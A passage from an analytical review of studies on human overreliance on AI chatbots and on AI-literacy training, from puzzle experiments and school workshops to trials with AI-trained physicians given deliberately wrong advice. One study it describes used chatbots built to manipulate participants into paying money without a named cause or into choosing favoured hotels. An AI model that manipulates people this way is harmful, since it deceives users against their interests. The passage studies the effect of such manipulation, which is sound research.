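As Fok and Weld's example showed, following a system that is usually right can be sensible. Shaw and Nave agree, and describe the behaviour they study as "not inherently irrational". The results of their first experiment partly support this. Although the chatbot was wrong half of the time, people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone.

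The same figures show how accurate a chatbot would need to be for access to do no harm. If it is right with probability a, and people go on using it as these participants did, the percentage of puzzles they solve is

71.0a + 31.5(1 − a)

This equals 45.8, the score of people working alone, when a is about 0.36. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the same people would solve 69% of the puzzles, and they would solve more if they consulted it more often. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is reasonable for puzzles but not for drug doses.

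Marcoccia and colleagues designed their experiments to rule out the defence that participants were sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. They argue that this can't explain why people followed advice that was nearly always wrong. But nobody told participants which model they were using or whether its answers were correct, so they could judge it only by their experience of other chatbots. In sample answers that the researchers collected in July 2026, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave an acceptable answer to five of the six questions. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile on average if the answer is more likely than not to be right. A participant who expected the chatbot to be as good as those models was therefore right to answer. The experiments show that trusting a bad source leads to losses, but not that the trust was unreasonable.

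People asked for less advice and gave more correct answers when a correct answer earned them 10 cents. This is harder to explain as well-founded trust, because the money should not change how accurate people believe a chatbot is. Many of those who weren't offered the money must have had doubts, or knowledge of their own, that they didn't bother to use.

Skipping the check may be reasonable when nothing depends on the answer. In the inequality from the previous section, L was close to zero for participants with no money at stake, so even a check of a few seconds wasn't worth making. With 20 cents at stake and half of the answers wrong, a perfect check of a puzzle gains 10 cents on average, leaving aside the lottery. For someone who values their time at $12 an hour, that justifies 30 seconds of work. Participants overrode answers more often when checking became worthwhile, as the cost-benefit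 account predicts.

In the 843-person experiment, people with money at stake answered "I don't know" to 41% of questions without the chatbot but only 8% with it. Saving effort explains this drop less well, because saying "I don't know" takes no more effort than copying the chatbot. Most people presumably believed the advice, or felt they ought to give an answer once they had one.

Neither team tested a chatbot that is nearly always right, so we can't tell from these data whether people rely too much on one. Marcoccia and colleagues name this as an open question. The teams also didn't ask participants how accurate they thought the chatbot was, so we can't compare participants' behaviour with their beliefs. An experiment that tested such a chatbot, asked participants to estimate its accuracy, and told some of them the true error rate would separate mistaken beliefs from a failure to act on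 correct ones, which call for different training.

Even where the defence succeeds, it only justifies trusting the model over one's own guess, not skipping a quick check. If one citation in 20 is wrong and the other figures from the earlier citation example stay the same, a one-minute look-up still saves almost three minutes on average. A course may help people a lot by getting them to look things up, but there is little benefit in persuading them to trust their own memory over a good model.

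### After the chatbot is gone

Relying on a chatbot may be sensible each time and still make people worse at checking answers later. Two teams have studied how people perform after using a chatbot. They planted no errors and took steps to make sure its answers were right.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, MIT Media Lab, 2025) reports an experiment in which 67 people judged whether news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. In each of three sessions over four weeks, they judged four items alone, discussed the same items with GPT-4o, then judged new ones alone. GPT-4o could search the web, and the researchers had tested it beforehand and removed the few items it misjudged. Participants received $8 per session and $3 for completing all three, with nothing extra for accuracy.

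Discussing an item with the assistant raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But when people then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The whole decline came from people increasingly taking fake items for real, while their judgement of real items barely changed.

The study had no comparison group without the assistant, so boredom or another change over the month could explain the decline. Tiredness within sessions could also explain it, if it grew worse from one session to the next. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the assistant, fell by only 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The study is therefore weak evidence of lasting harm, but better evidence that people learned little from a month of discussing news with an assistant that explained why items were real or fake. This suggests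 that showing people good checks in a course does not replace having them make the checks themselves.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, compared participants who had help from a chatbot with others who worked without it throughout. The first group worked on a series of problems with GPT-5, which had each problem and its solution in its instructions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. Everyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on correct answers. The results are for the last three problems.

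| Experiment | Solved, after chatbot | Solved, never had it | Skipped, after chatbot | Skipped, never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 354 people | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, 667 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, 201 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with the chatbot could reach three by copying its answers. This excluded 26% of the people without the chatbot and only 3% of those with it, so the remaining comparison group was probably better at fractions than the chatbot group. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on an unaided test at the start. The gap in problems solved shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Both differences were significant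 in the reading experiment.

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with the chatbot said they had mainly asked it for answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%. People chose how to use the chatbot, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for hints caused the better results.

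The comparison groups also had more practice, because they worked through all the earlier problems themselves and saw the solution whenever they made a mistake. The people with the chatbot may therefore have missed a chance to improve rather than lost an ability they had. Either way, they were less able to do the work alone for the next few minutes, and nobody tested them after that.

The loss of skill that worries Ibrahim and colleagues would matter most for checks that repeat part of the work, such as redoing a calculation or rereading a passage to see whether a summary is fair. It should matter less for looking up a citation, which depends more on access to the source than on skill. People who have just used a chatbot may also give up sooner on checks that involve redoing work. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, which would raise c,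 the perceived effort of checking.

That link to checking is an inference, because participants in these experiments solved new problems and never judged a chatbot's answer. Checking may be easier than solving because there is already an answer to test, or seeing the answer may make an error harder to notice. A direct test would let people use a reliable chatbot for a while, then introduce some wrong answers and compare how many they catch with how many people new to the task catch.

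## Tests of literacy texts, tutorials and classroom workshops

Shaw and Nave's participants caught more of a chatbot's errors when they were given pay and feedback, although nobody had taught them how to find the errors. Most schools can't pay pupils for right answers, but they can hand out a page on how chatbots work and where they fail.

### A four-minute text

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested an AI literacy text on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. The 19 students randomly assigned to the full text read about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, and saw screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only the text's opening, a general introduction to ChatGPT. The full text took 4.3 minutes to read on average and the introduction 0.9.

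The students then worked through eight maths puzzles from a competition for pupils four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with an answer that GPT-4o had generated, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Students first decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and those who declined chose from four others. Some of the wrong answers had obvious faults. In a puzzle about weighing objects, ChatGPT calculated that one object weighed minus 200 grams, but 19 of the 36 students used its answer.

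| | Full text (19 students) | Introduction only (17 students) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% | −7.2 (−27 to +13) |
| Right answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% | +17.7 (+2 to +33) |

The intervals, calculated from the averages and spreads that Puppart and Aru published, are wide because the trial was small. The text may have halved the acceptance of wrong answers or raised it by 13 points. Skitka's best briefing cut commission errors by about a third. A cut of that size would be 19 points here, well inside the interval, so the Estonian result doesn't contradict hers. A trial with this few students has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the benefit is at least about 28 points. If the true effect is the seven points observed, a trial would need about 260 students in each group to have the same chance of detecting it.

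The data in Puppart and Aru's study do not rule out a large effect. Puppart and Aru suggest that any significant effect found in a larger trial would probably not be large, and they may be right.

The evidence that the text did some harm is stronger. Students who read it accepted an average of 0.3 fewer wrong answers out of four than the control group, but rejected 0.7 more right ones. Their d′, calculated from the group averages, was 0.37, compared with 0.73 for the control group. This resembles course A in the earlier worked example, which raised suspicion without improving discrimination. However, the rejection of right answers was one of seven comparisons between the groups, so the difference (p = 0.025) could still be due to chance.

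A good explanation remains that the text simply put students off ChatGPT. Puppart and Aru doubt this because a general aversion should also have made students reject more wrong answers, but rejections of wrong answers did rise, by seven points. Rejections of right answers rose by 18 points, and the gap between the two increases is well within the noise of a trial this small.

Students who rejected a wrong answer usually did not find the right one. Across both groups, students rejected 69 wrong answers and then chose correctly 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Even a text that taught these students to spot every error might have helped them little.

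Students who took longer over ChatGPT's wrong answers accepted fewer of them, which Puppart and Aru link to slower and more careful thinking. But students who took longer over its right answers also rejected more of them.

Puppart and Aru excluded five students who had finished the full text in under 30 seconds, which removed careless readers from that group alone. This may have made the text's results look better than they would in a school, where pupils who skim the page can't be excluded.

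### Earlier texts about other kinds of AI

Puppart and Aru contrast their result with two earlier successes. Chiang and Yin (2021) reduced overreliance by giving people a short text warning that an AI performs worse on data unlike any it has seen before. Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a five-minute text on AI literacy reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Neither study tested a language model in ordinary use, and Puppart and Aru note that people may trust a simulated system differently from ChatGPT.

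The texts also differed in content. Chiang and Yin's warning told readers when to doubt the AI, which a general account of hallucination doesn't do. Skitka's briefing described the mistakes people make with an aid, whereas the Estonian text described the mistakes ChatGPT makes. Content is a plausible explanation for the different results, but this is a guess, because none of these studies compared the kinds of content with the same system and similar readers.

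Advocates of AI literacy also cite surveys. In one that Puppart and Aru describe, clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose the treatment an AI recommended than those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. But clinicians who know about machine learning probably differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as their confidence in their own judgement, so the survey doesn't show that teaching the others about machine learning would make them less likely to follow an AI's recommendation.

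### Practice on a model's own errors

If knowing when a model fails helps people, onboarding could teach them this. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes software that prepares such lessons. The software compares people's decisions with a model's and looks for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the model too little or too much. A language model then describes each group in a phrase such as "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night".

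In each lesson, learners first tried one case from a group while seeing the AI's answer, then found out whether their answer and the AI's were correct. Next they saw a description of the group, more cases from it, and advice to use or ignore the AI in such cases. At the end they repeated the lessons in which they had made a mistake. This format, practice with feedback on real errors, seemed the most promising at the start.

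Mozannar and colleagues tried the lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an older image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. Everyone who worked with the AI, with or without lessons, first saw a summary of how accurate it was.

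| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, correct | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone, correct | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons, correct | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons, correct | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Pressed "use AI answer", without → with lessons | 16.5% → 25.5% | 40.0% → 40.6% |

The lessons improved accuracy on the photographs by 5.4 points. There were 50 people in each group, and the gain remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. But people also used the AI's answer more often after the lessons, so some of the gain may have come from less underreliance. The accuracy figures combine mistakes from overreliance and underreliance, so they can't show whether people accepted fewer wrong answers.

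Another group practised with feedback on cases that different software had picked, without any descriptions, and scored 80.4%. This was not significantly better than having no lessons, so Mozannar and colleagues infer that their own lessons did more than familiarise people with the task. However, the 2.2-point gap between the two kinds of practice could be due to chance.

In an earlier version of the training, described in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), learners had to describe the patterns themselves. Mozannar and colleagues report that only half did so accurately, and that these learners then performed significantly better. The later lessons gave everyone a ready-made description instead.

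Mozannar and colleagues directly tested this kind of onboarding with a language model on exam questions, and the lessons had no measurable effect. They suggest two reasons. People were much less able to answer the questions than GPT-3.5, so they had little basis for overruling it. GPT-3.5's explanations also often included expressions of uncertainty, so even untrained people could see when to be careful.

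Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) offer two further reasons in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. First, the software's descriptions of failure patterns may have been poor. When the researchers used the same software to look for patterns they already knew about, its descriptions scored at most 3.25 out of 5 for how well they matched those patterns. Second, accuracy may be the wrong measure, because someone who correctly expects the model to fail on a statistics question may not be able to answer it either.

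Stringham and colleagues therefore measured whether people could predict the model's errors. They asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions. The participants then learned about its strengths and weaknesses from the descriptions in the earlier study and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 predicted the model's failures better the second time, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations).

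The study had no untrained group, so part of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice. Stringham and colleagues also didn't measure reliance. Participants decided whether to consult the AI before they saw its answer, which is easier than doubting a fluent answer already on the screen.

The lessons made some predictions worse. The share of correct predictions fell from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning, and from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues found that participants seemed to apply descriptions to questions they didn't fit. Learning when a model fails can therefore lead to new mistakes if people misjudge which questions the lesson applies to.

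They also proposed a way to decide which failures are worth teaching. For any group of similar questions, they calculate

coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

A group with high coverage contains many of the model's errors, and people lose few right answers by avoiding the model in a group with a high error ratio. Stringham and colleagues sorted a set of school maths problems by the skill each required, leaving out one skill with no right answers. They looked for groups with at least one wrong answer for every two right ones. GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2% of its errors.

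A person who learned that one pattern and never used GPT-4o for such problems would still encounter almost nine-tenths of its errors. This is a serious problem for failure-based onboarding, because a better model may have fewer failure patterns large enough to teach. The comparison covers one set of maths problems and two models that are now old, and finer categories might reveal other patterns. But a hospital that trained its staff this way would also have to rewrite its lessons whenever the supplier changed the model.

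### A two-hour workshop with pupils

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) taught pupils a general routine instead of a list of failures. Their two-hour workshop at a French middle school explained how language models generate text and why they can be wrong. Pupils then worked in small groups, starting from a goal and a draft prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or continued the conversation if needed.

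Two days later, 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 used a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini, to solve six science problems. Of these pupils, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the six prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but nobody told the pupils this. For each problem, pupils used the suggested prompt or wrote their own, judged the reply, asked more questions if they wished and wrote a final answer.

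| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| d′ for good and poor prompts | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Follow-up questions more than doubled, which was the clearest change. This comparison covers only cases where pupils had accepted a poor prompt, and the workshop reduced the number of those cases. If it led the most alert pupils to reject poor prompts, the pupils still in the comparison were probably less careful, so the true effect on follow-up questions may be even larger.

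The evidence on discrimination is less clear. Here d′ measures how well pupils told good prompts from poor ones, not right answers from wrong ones. It was higher after the workshop, but not significantly (p = 0.15), and the data are compatible with effects from a slight loss to a gain of about 0.6. The workshop may have made pupils better judges of prompts, or just less willing to accept any prompt they hadn't written.

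Workshop pupils' judgements of whether a reply was correct also depended more on the quality of the prompt that produced it. Poor prompts usually led to poor replies, so this suggests the pupils had become better at judging replies. But Clerc and colleagues didn't collect the conversations, to protect privacy, so they used the type of prompt as a stand-in for the quality of the reply. They couldn't check each judgement against the reply the pupil had seen.

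Another result suggests that the workshop taught some skill as well as suspicion. When pupils without the workshop replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers scored about 4.3 points lower than when they accepted one, but workshop pupils showed no such drop. Suspicion leads to worse answers if pupils reject a good prompt without knowing what one needs to contain.

The difference in final scores was small, and the evidence for it is borderline. Clerc and colleagues' rank-based test gave p = 0.04, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the difference in averages runs from about −0.2 to 2.4 points. Both calculations treat the pupils as independent, but the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, and pupils in one class share a teacher and often a level of ability. A few strong classes in the workshop group could produce a one-point gap, and Clerc and colleagues say that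 they cannot rule out differences in science ability.

Absences create a similar problem. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test because of end-of-year scheduling. If they were weaker or less motivated than their classmates, their absence would have raised the workshop group's average even if the teaching had no effect.

Clerc and colleagues deliberately excluded outside sources from the workshop, so they neither taught pupils to check facts elsewhere nor measured whether pupils did. Asking the same chatbot a follow-up question isn't an independent check. They also set aside the question of when not to use AI at all. The study is the best evidence here that a short course can change what people do with a chatbot, but it provides little evidence about whether they will verify what they read.

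Most of the change would not have shown up in questionnaires. Pupils' answers to a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI changed little after the workshop, and their scores on it had almost no correlation with their final scores (r = 0.01).

### Playing the part of the model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a 15-minute online tutorial in which participants act out the training of a language model. They choose likely next words, imitate sample answers and pick the better of two acceptable replies, while a score shows how well the "model" is learning. Examples show how a model can pick up stereotypes or use emotional appeals.

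Fan and colleagues had 274 American adults either work through LLMimic or watch a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to extract money without naming any cause, or recommended hotels while giving priority to certain ones. The researchers recorded whether participants paid or chose a favoured hotel.

After LLMimic, participants rated their own AI literacy higher (55.2 against 51.4 on a scale from 10 to 70), and the odds that the chatbot persuaded them were 42% lower. In the scenario with no named cause, 32.4% of the people who had watched the video agreed to pay. If the overall effect applied equally there, LLMimic would lower this to about 22%. But given the 95% interval for the effect, that share could be anywhere from 14% to just under 32%, so the true benefit could be negligible.

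Participants also knew that the payments were imaginary and the chatbot conversation was pretend, so the study doesn't show whether the tutorial would help people refuse a convincing appeal at home or save them real money.

Persuasion also differs from overreliance. Donating to a children's charity isn't a wrong answer, so people who refuse haven't necessarily judged better. LLMimic reduced persuasion in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it may make people resist good requests as well as bad ones. They see some signs of better judgement, since participants who gave to the charity gave more on average after LLMimic than after the video, while those who paid without a named cause paid less. But these averages exclude everyone who refused, and the tutorial may have changed who refused.

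Participants in the experiment who rated their literacy higher were no less likely to give in to persuasion, and a statistical analysis found no evidence that higher self-rated literacy explained the tutorial's effect. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, so it doesn't explain the effect either. The effect may have come from the tutorial's examples of manipulation, or from something the questionnaire didn't measure. A rise in self-rated literacy alone is therefore little reason to expect that a course will change behaviour.

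### Two medical courses with no control group

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a practice case. The students ranked the likely diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and then ranked them again. The second ranking was more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26, which leaves 94 with no change.

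The researchers describe no group that did the case without the lecture, so the figures show the effect of consulting the chatbot but not the effect of the lecture. The 26 students whose accuracy fell had all attended the lecture, and it is unknown whether more would have lost accuracy without it.

Students with the lowest first scores improved most with the chatbot. It may have helped them more than it helped others, but they also had the most room to improve, and some had probably been unlucky on the first attempt.

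Both students who improved and students who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues take this as consistent with automation bias, since the students didn't seem to distinguish helpful from harmful influence. But anyone who changes a ranking after reading a chatbot's reply would naturally call the reply influential. A better test would be to ask students which of their changes they believed were improvements.

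Stephenson, Daum and colleagues ran a 30-minute workshop for doctors training in internal medicine at the Mayo Clinic (*Beyond the Black Box*, 2026). The doctors put a fictional patient's case to a chatbot of their choice and compared the replies in small groups. They then learned to check a reply by rephrasing the question and asking the model to justify its answer, comparing the claims with clinical guidelines or published research, and considering whether the advice suits the patient. The instructor told them to check more thoroughly when a mistake could do more harm, in line with the earlier inequality.

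Of 72 doctors who could attend, 53 answered a survey before the workshop and 44 answered one after it. The share who felt confident in appraising AI output rose from 60.4% to 79.5%, and the share concerned about inaccurate predictions rose from 69.8% to 88.6%. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't match each doctor's answers before and after. They also had no control group and didn't test whether anyone got better at finding errors. A doctor who becomes more confident without becoming more skilled may check less carefully than before.

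OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool that Stephenson and colleagues used in the workshop discussions, seemed to give more consistent advice and follow the guidelines more closely as the workshops went on. This made it harder to find cases that clearly showed its limitations, a problem other instructors will also face. The researchers recommend updating the cases regularly and choosing borderline decisions, where replies still differ.

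### Dose, practice, delay and outcome

| Study | Training | Practice | Time until test | Comparison group | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | 4-minute text | None | Same session | Yes, random | Accepting right and wrong answers |
| Mozannar and colleagues | Short lessons on failure patterns | Real cases with feedback | Same session | Yes | Correct decisions |
| Stringham and colleagues | Descriptions of failure patterns | Practice questions | Same session | None | Predicting errors |
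| Clerc and colleagues | 2-hour workshop | Writing prompts and judging replies | 2 days | Yes, by class | Prompts, follow-ups and scores |
| Fan and colleagues | 15-minute role play | Acting as the model | Same session | Yes, random | Being persuaded |
| Hayden and colleagues | Lecture | One case with a chatbot | Not stated | None described | Accuracy before and after AI |
| Stephenson and colleagues | 30-minute workshop | One case with a chatbot | Straight afterwards | None | Confidence and concern |

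The French workshop gave pupils two hours of practice, while the Estonian text took four minutes to read, so the workshop's better results in the table could come from either its length or the practice. The French pupils were also younger, and the tasks were different. Clerc and colleagues counted behaviours that they had just taught, and they might have found a smaller effect if they had planted wrong answers, as Puppart and Aru did. A fair comparison would give one group two hours of reading and discussion and another two hours of practice, then set both the same test.

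More practice might not have helped Mozannar and colleagues' participants with the exam questions. The same kind of lesson worked for traffic lights, a task people could do about as well as the AI, but failed for the exam questions, where they were 20 points behind it. The Estonian students had a similar difficulty, since most of those who rejected a wrong answer couldn't find the right one. Training in when to doubt a model seems most useful to people who have something better to turn to, such as their own knowledge or a reliable source.

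Clerc and colleagues tested pupils two days after the workshop, the longest delay that any of these studies reports. Pupils who remember to ask follow-up questions after two days may forget by the end of term. The test also resembled the workshop, because pupils again received a suggested prompt with each problem and had to decide explicitly whether to use it. In ordinary homework, they have to remember to make that decision themselves.

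None of these studies measured whether trained people opened an outside source more often. Stephenson and colleagues taught doctors to open one but didn't record whether they did. Puppart and Aru showed students a screenshot of an answer to a maths puzzle, which the students could check only by working through the puzzle themselves.

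## Trials with trained physicians and consultants

Physicians and management consultants who reject a chatbot's answer in their own field can often find a better one, unlike most of the Estonian students, so training in how to use a language model should be more likely to help them. Some readers take the results of trials in these two professions as evidence that training works, and others as evidence that it fails.

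Both readings can involve confusing a trial of trained people with a trial of training. To test a course, a researcher randomly decides who takes it. In a trial of trained people, everyone has taken the course, and the researcher randomly varies something else, such as who may use the model or whether its advice is right. This shows how much that factor affects people who have taken the course, but not what effect the course had.

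### Giving trained physicians a model

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran two randomised trials with physicians in Pakistan. The first, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, took place between December 2024 and May 2025 and involved 60 licensed physicians trained in AI, including language models specifically. After the training, the researchers randomly assigned some to use a language model alongside their usual reference sources and the others to use those sources alone.

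Each physician had 75 minutes for up to six written patient cases. Experts marked each physician's list of possible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, and proposed next steps. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

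The model alone scored about 83%, which was 11.5 points higher than the physicians who had access to it. The physicians may have rejected some of its correct suggestions or prompted it less skilfully than the researchers did. Either way, training them only to doubt the model more would probably have lowered their scores.

Qazi and colleagues conclude from the trial that there is a critical need for AI education. The comparison can't support this, because the physicians with and without the model had received the same education. These trained physicians gained 27 points from the model, but untrained physicians might have gained fewer, as many, or more.

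### Why an earlier American trial can't fill the gap

An older trial gives an imperfect estimate of what untrained physicians would have gained. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 25 American physicians access to GPT-4 and compared them with 25 who had only conventional sources (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Access made almost no difference, which is why the result was influential, although GPT-4 is now several generations old.

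| | Goh and colleagues | First Lahore trial |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 50, United States | 58, Pakistan |
| Training in language models | None described | Everyone |
| Time for up to six cases | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score without the model | 74% | 42.6% |
| Score with the model | 76% | 71.4% |
| Adjusted gain (95% interval) | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) |
| Model alone | 92% | About 83% |

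The American scores are medians and the Lahore scores are means.

In the American trial, all 22 physicians whose conversations with GPT-4 were preserved had used it (the other three records were lost), so lack of use doesn't explain the result. GPT-4 alone did much better than the physicians who had access to it, so they evidently failed to benefit from many of its good answers. Goh and colleagues suggested that training in writing prompts might help.

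The Lahore trial can appear to confirm that suggestion. Its trained physicians closed about 70% of the gap between unaided physicians and the model alone, compared with about 12% in the American trial. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a study of an assistant that makes suggestions during a consultation, says recent work suggests that such support helps more when combined with AI-literacy training.

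The comparison is unsafe because the groups without a model also scored very differently, at about 74% in the American trial and 43% in the Lahore trial. That gap is larger than the entire gain in the Lahore trial. Knowing how to use a language model could hardly have helped or hurt physicians who weren't using one, so the gap must have another cause, such as harder cases, stricter marking or the physicians' medical experience. The Lahore physicians also had much more room to improve.

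The task can also affect the result. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 practising physicians answered questions about managing patients, which involves balancing treatments, tests and risks. The trial began in the same month as the American diagnostic trial and also used GPT-4. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, the physicians with GPT-4 scored higher this time but took longer. When one trial shows a gain and another does not, the difference therefore need not come from training.

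Comparing groups within one trial avoids most of these problems. Goh and colleagues compared physicians who used language models more than once a month with those who used them less. GPT-4 raised scores by 5 points in the first group and lowered them by half a point in the second. But the confidence intervals run from −7 to 16 and from −8 to 7, so the trial can't show whether experience helped. People also choose how often they use a chatbot, so comparing them by experience is a poor substitute for assigning some of them to training.

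### Wrong advice after 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the second Lahore trial, held in the summer of 2025. Unlike in the first trial, the researchers planted errors in the model's answers. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI-literacy course, whereas the Estonian students spent about four minutes reading their text.

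The course covered what language models can do, how to write requests that get useful answers (prompt engineering), and how to evaluate the output critically. Only the last part was directly about catching errors, so the physicians spent fewer than 20 hours learning or practicing that skill.

The researchers randomly divided the physicians into two groups of 22 and gave them 75 minutes for six cases. One group could consult ChatGPT-4o's original recommendations, and the other could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Everyone could use conventional sources and was free to ignore ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises medical research, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT and that the deliberate errors were clinically significant.

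Physicians with the original advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those with the altered advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points. The physicians' top-ranked diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the altered advice.

The 14-point gap is an average over six cases, but ChatGPT's advice contained errors in only three. If those errors didn't affect scores on the other three, physicians lost about 28 points on each case with wrong advice. If the 30% who didn't consult ChatGPT lost nothing, those who did lost about 40 points on each of those cases. These estimates are rough, because a physician who noticed one error may have become more suspicious of good advice on the next case.

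Part of the loss may have come from missing good advice, because physicians who received bad advice on a case also went without the correct advice that the other group had. If correct advice added 27.5 points, the gain from access in the first Lahore trial, wrong advice would have left physicians about where they would have been with no advice. If correct advice added only two points, as in the American trial, almost the whole loss came from being misled. A third group without ChatGPT would have shown which estimate was closer.

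Even trials by the same team are hard to compare. Physicians given correct advice scored 84.9% in the second Lahore trial, while physicians with a model scored 71.4% in the first. The second trial supplied recommendations for each case, which may have been easier to use than a chatbot, and the participants may also have differed.

### The missing untrained group

*Trust or Verify?* (2025), the protocol for the second trial, states that the trial aimed to measure the extent and patterns of automation bias among physicians. The trial didn't need an untrained group for that, but would need one to show whether the course protected anyone.

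| | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained physicians | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Untrained physicians | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown |

The protection from the course is the loss that wrong advice causes among untrained physicians minus the loss it causes among trained ones. The Lahore result is compatible with the course making physicians less vulnerable to wrong advice, more vulnerable, or neither. If untrained physicians lost 28 points, the course halved the loss. If they lost 14, it gave no protection. If they lost only 7, perhaps because they consulted ChatGPT less, it made physicians more vulnerable.

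AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, overlooks this. It presents the trial as evidence against the belief that physicians trained to use AI critically will catch errors, and calls the problem one of neurobiology, not education. It also attributes the 14-point loss to "AI exposure", although both groups had access to ChatGPT's advice. The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of this training. That is useful to a hospital that plans to rely on training alone, but it doesn't show that the hospital would be just as safe without the training.

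Measuring how well the course protects physicians against wrong advice would take a larger trial. If scores varied as much as in the second trial, four groups of 44 physicians (176 in all) would be enough to estimate this protection about as precisely as that trial estimated the harm from wrong advice. Detecting a protective effect of 7 points as reliably as one of 14 points would take about 700 physicians. A later Lahore trial of nudges also recruited only physicians with AI training, so it tested the nudge but not the training.

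### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Qazi and colleagues conclude that the wrong advice did harm by inducing automation bias. But any plausible wrong information might have done similar harm, even if it had come from a colleague.

If physicians defer to ChatGPT because it is a machine, the same wrong advice should mislead them less when it comes from a colleague. If they are using the information they have, its source should matter little. The trial had no group that received the errors from a colleague, so its scores don't show which explanation is right. A lower score also doesn't show that physicians stopped looking for evidence themselves, which is part of the definition of automation bias. Some may have looked carefully and still found the wrong diagnosis convincing.

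Other evidence somewhat supports the idea that a suggestion's source matters little. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of AI in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, describes research in which physicians were more likely to accept correct suggested diagnoses than to reject incorrect ones. That tendency would make wrong suggestions harmful whatever their source. A chatbot's fluent prose may make its errors more persuasive, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly.

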